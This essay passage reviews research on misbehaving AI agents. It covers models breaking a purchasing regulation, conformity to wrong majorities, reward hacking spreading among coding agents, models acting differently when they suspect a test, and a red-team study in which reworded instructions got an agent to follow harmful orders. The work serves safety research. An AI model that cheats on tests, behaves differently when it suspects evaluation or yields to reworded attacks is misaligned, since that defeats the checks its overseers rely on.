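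A team also has to choose a remedy for the misbehaviour it finds, and the rate of misbehaviour alone is a poor guide to which one will work. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation covered large purchases, and certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. Compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. When employees pressed for an exception, an instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked raised compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast but by only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash, which had started at 8% and so had plenty of room to improve.

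Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt only stated the requirement. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, roughly the amount saved by choosing the cheapest supplier, compliance fell to 34%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study in which parents picked up their children late more often after day-care centres introduced a fine. Leaving the fine out of Gemini's prompt is an easy remedy, but nobody would think of it from the violation rate alone. The cause is in the prompt, so engineers can find it without looking inside the model.

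### Three remedies for following a wrong majority

Suppose five agents wrongly report that a software update is safe, and a sixth agent follows them. If the sixth agent overrates its peers, telling it how reliable they are should help. If it seeks their approval, letting it answer privately should help. If it is continuing a pattern, as models may have done in the shock experiment, neither change will help much, and the engineer has to remove the repeated answers from the prompt.

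The cause also affects where else the problem will appear. An agent that seeks approval should be fairly safe when it reads anonymous documents. An agent that continues patterns could go wrong wherever a claim appears several times, such as in a page of search results.

Hu and Qu (2026) tested how much of the effect depends on having peers in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Six small open models answered a question, read six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and answered again. The table shows how often they abandoned a correct answer.

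| What the model read before answering again | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six assertions with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same assertions from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same assertions from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| Six assertions of an option that did not exist | 15.2% |

Approval can't explain the 66.5%, because nobody was there to give it. Copying is also an unlikely explanation, since paraphrasing the six lines made almost no difference and the models mostly ignored the option that didn't exist. The models seem to have treated bare assertions as evidence and given them far too much weight. Some of the changes may reflect instability, though, since the models abandoned 25.7% of their right answers even when all six lines gave the right answer.

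A private ballot would probably not help these models much, though it might be more helpful for the models that responded to the named ballot of Bito and colleagues. Deleting the assertions would prevent many errors, but it would also prevent some corrections, because the models corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers when the six lines were right.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents in a team can pass on bad conduct as well as wrong answers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports this for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code tailored to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the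 faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

This design avoids a difficulty with conformity experiments, where the right response depends on how reliable the peers are. Here an agent should never cheat, whatever its teammates do.

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models, with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, in which code that had passed the visible tests was labeled "accepted". When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

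Teammates weren't the only cause. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 runs. Without it, team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68. Comparing 7% with 94% therefore exaggerates the influence of teammates. A fairer comparison varies only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

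| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single cheat produced most of the increase. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

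Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and no code had a label. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% within three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of contagion than the experiments with a planted record, because chance decided which agents had cheating neighbours only in the first round. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheaters.

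### Where the agents resemble people, and where they don't

Vaid expected cheating to spread because research on descriptive norms (what others in a group visibly do) shows that people break rules more often after seeing signs that others have broken them, particularly if the group approves. The agents' behaviour partly fits this pattern. They cheated more when the record contained more cheats, and the same cheat spread further when labelled "accepted" than when labelled "rejected".

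Honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single warning in the team chat cut the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Asch's students were similarly less likely to conform when they had an honest partner. But the warning repeated the rule, so it may have worked as an instruction rather than as a sign of dissent. It also worked poorly once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated after reading it.

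Rejecting the cheat reduced copying less than we would expect if agents copied because acceptance showed what the group tolerated. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat went on to cheat. No people did the same task, so we don't know how many would have copied a rejected cheat.

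Vaid's other explanation is that agents learn how to cheat from the record, which contains working code, whereas an agent working alone has to invent a cheat. When lone agents were shown a working cheat with no author, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 who weren't shown one. Attributing the cheat to an accepted teammate made no difference.

The purchasing experiment offers some support for this explanation. News that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. Buying from a cheaper supplier takes no skill, so the news contained a warning but no method to learn. In Vaid's experiment, the record of a penalised cheat contained both. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models and tasks differed. If agents are learning the method, the system should delete rejected cheats from the record as well as label them. Vaid proposes testing this, and recommends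 that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

These results may not hold for every model. Vaid's first 14 experiments all used GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking with earlier Claude and GPT models. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat from a teammate's code in 51.5% to 84.9% of submissions, depending on the number of examples, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. With a different kind of cheat, Claude's rate was below 20%. A team that tested only one model on one kind of cheat could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which model and cheat it chose.

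### Models that recognise a test

Vaid's problems come from a published benchmark, and models are good at recognising such material. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own earlier runs, it identified at least 98.9% of runs from every type of traditional test as tests, including coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. It classified only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Recognising a test can't explain why an accepted cheat raised cheating in Vaid's experiments, since the conditions used the same kind of problem, but it could affect how often agents cheat overall.

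Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers scored highest among that developer's models. But this ability distorts a test only if models behave differently when they think they are being tested.

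Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, investigated how models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. They compare this to the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to act differently when they know someone is observing them. They first collected passages in which three open reasoning models mentioned that a request might be a test. They then trained a simple classifier to detect the internal activity behind those passages, and edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken that activity.

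The models then received 150 harmful requests, each in two versions. One version might ask for a forged transcript from Stanford University, and the other for a forged transcript from "Test University". The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model and version of the request | Unedited | Edited towards test awareness | Edited away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, real name | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
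| QwQ-32B, made-up name | 69.7% | 85.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, real name | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, made-up name | 37.5% | 42.2% | 68.0% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, real name | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, made-up name | 20.8% | 40.2% | 15.4% |

Test awareness made QwQ and Distill-Qwen more compliant with harmful requests, perhaps because a test has no real consequences, so testing would make them look more dangerous than they are. Reducing Qwen3's awareness made it much more compliant, so testing would make it look safer than it is. However, Qwen3 complied more whether the edit raised or lowered its awareness, so editing may also have weakened its refusals in general. An edit of the same size in a random direction would help to check this. On two other sets of prompts, the edits did not significantly change how often the models carried out harmful requests. The study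 is good evidence that awareness can change behaviour, but it does not reliably measure how much.

The distortion could be serious. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. If it misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time otherwise, it will misbehave in about 2% of tests and 19% of real conversations. If those two rates are swapped, it will misbehave in about 20% of tests and 3% of real conversations. Researchers can't correct for this unless they know how the particular model reacts when it suspects a test.

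Asking a model whether it suspects a test doesn't solve the problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentioned being tested in evaluations and in real use, but cautions that not mentioning a test doesn't prove the model is unaware of it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), all six models had internal activity that distinguished test prompts from real ones. According to research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), training models on information about evaluations may make them behave more safely without mentioning evaluations.

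For this reason, classic experiments are especially poor guides to deployment. Naming Asch's study was enough to make one of the models Bose tested conform. Even without the name, the task doesn't look like ordinary work, because users rarely ask an agent to match lines after five colleagues have all given the same obviously wrong answer.

### Agents in live settings

Observing agents at work avoids some of these problems, but it makes causes harder to identify. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual machines for *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. One researcher persuaded an agent to follow a "constitution" that the researcher could secretly edit. The agent refused about half of the harmful instructions the researcher added, but it eventually complied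 with all of them after the researcher reworded them. This fits the laboratory evidence on prompt sensitivity.

In another case, a researcher emailed two agents, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor controlled the owner's account on Discord, a messaging service. The agents rightly rejected the story, but they checked it by asking the supposedly compromised Discord account, and each made the other more confident in this worthless check. Real groups of agents can evidently treat a shared source as independent confirmation. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

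A much larger study, *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), followed about 148,000 agents for a month on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their communities developed recurring styles of post and complained about posts that didn't follow them. Feng and colleagues see a resemblance to human conformity. But under 6% of posts clearly matched the interests in an agent's own description, and only 2.9% of the pairs that interacted commented on each other's posts.

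Posts on Moltbook may also be similar because many owners gave their agents the same instructions, not because the agents conformed. More than half of all posts were commands for trading a digital token. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) also mentions a continuing debate about how many accounts really belong to agents and how much people are involved. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about how agents affect one another.

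Even a real case of agents copying misconduct can overstate how much they influenced each other. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents that picked up exploits from a shared message board may have found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling which agents see an example of cheating.

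### Conditions for using a human finding

Asch found that people conformed less to a wrong majority when one other person answered correctly. Suppose an engineer hopes to use this finding by adding a dissenting agent to a team that reviews software updates. She could test the idea on logged reviews, since repeating Asch's line-judgment task would reveal little about how her agents review updates. She would insert wrong verdicts from teammates in the usual format, then have the agent being tested continue each review with and without the dissenter. That agent should be no more likely to identify the altered reviews as tests than unaltered ones.

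This won't always be possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that there are many dangerous tasks developers probably don't yet give to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test even when the details are realistic. The engineer could then make some versions of the test more obviously artificial than others. If the agent behaves differently in those versions, she shouldn't trust the measured rate.

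She should also word the wrong verdicts and the dissent in many different ways and treat the wordings as her sample, because testing a single wording may show only that this one works.

She could use a rational benchmark to work out how much the dissenter should matter. Suppose the agent has no opinion of its own and its teammates are like the five independent peers in the earlier example, each right 70% of the time. If all five call an update safe, the odds are about 69 to 1 that they are right. If one dissents, the odds fall to (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, so the agent should still be about 93% sure of the majority's verdict. An agent that abandons the majority whenever anyone objects will block many good updates. The agent should ignore a dissenter that objects to everything, because its objections provide no information.

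The tests should include several current models, especially the exact version she plans to deploy. If one model benefits from the dissenter and another doesn't, she can't assume the human finding will hold for the next release. She should repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model.

Finally, she should record the error rates she expects with and without the dissenter, then compare them with the agents' error rates at work. Running some teams without a dissenter would show whether the dissenter, rather than some other change, affected the error rate. Researchers without access to private logs can use public conversations, but their predictions will be less accurate. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from a public collection gathered in 2023 and 2024, their predictions of which of two models would misbehave more in real use were correct 63.9% of the time.
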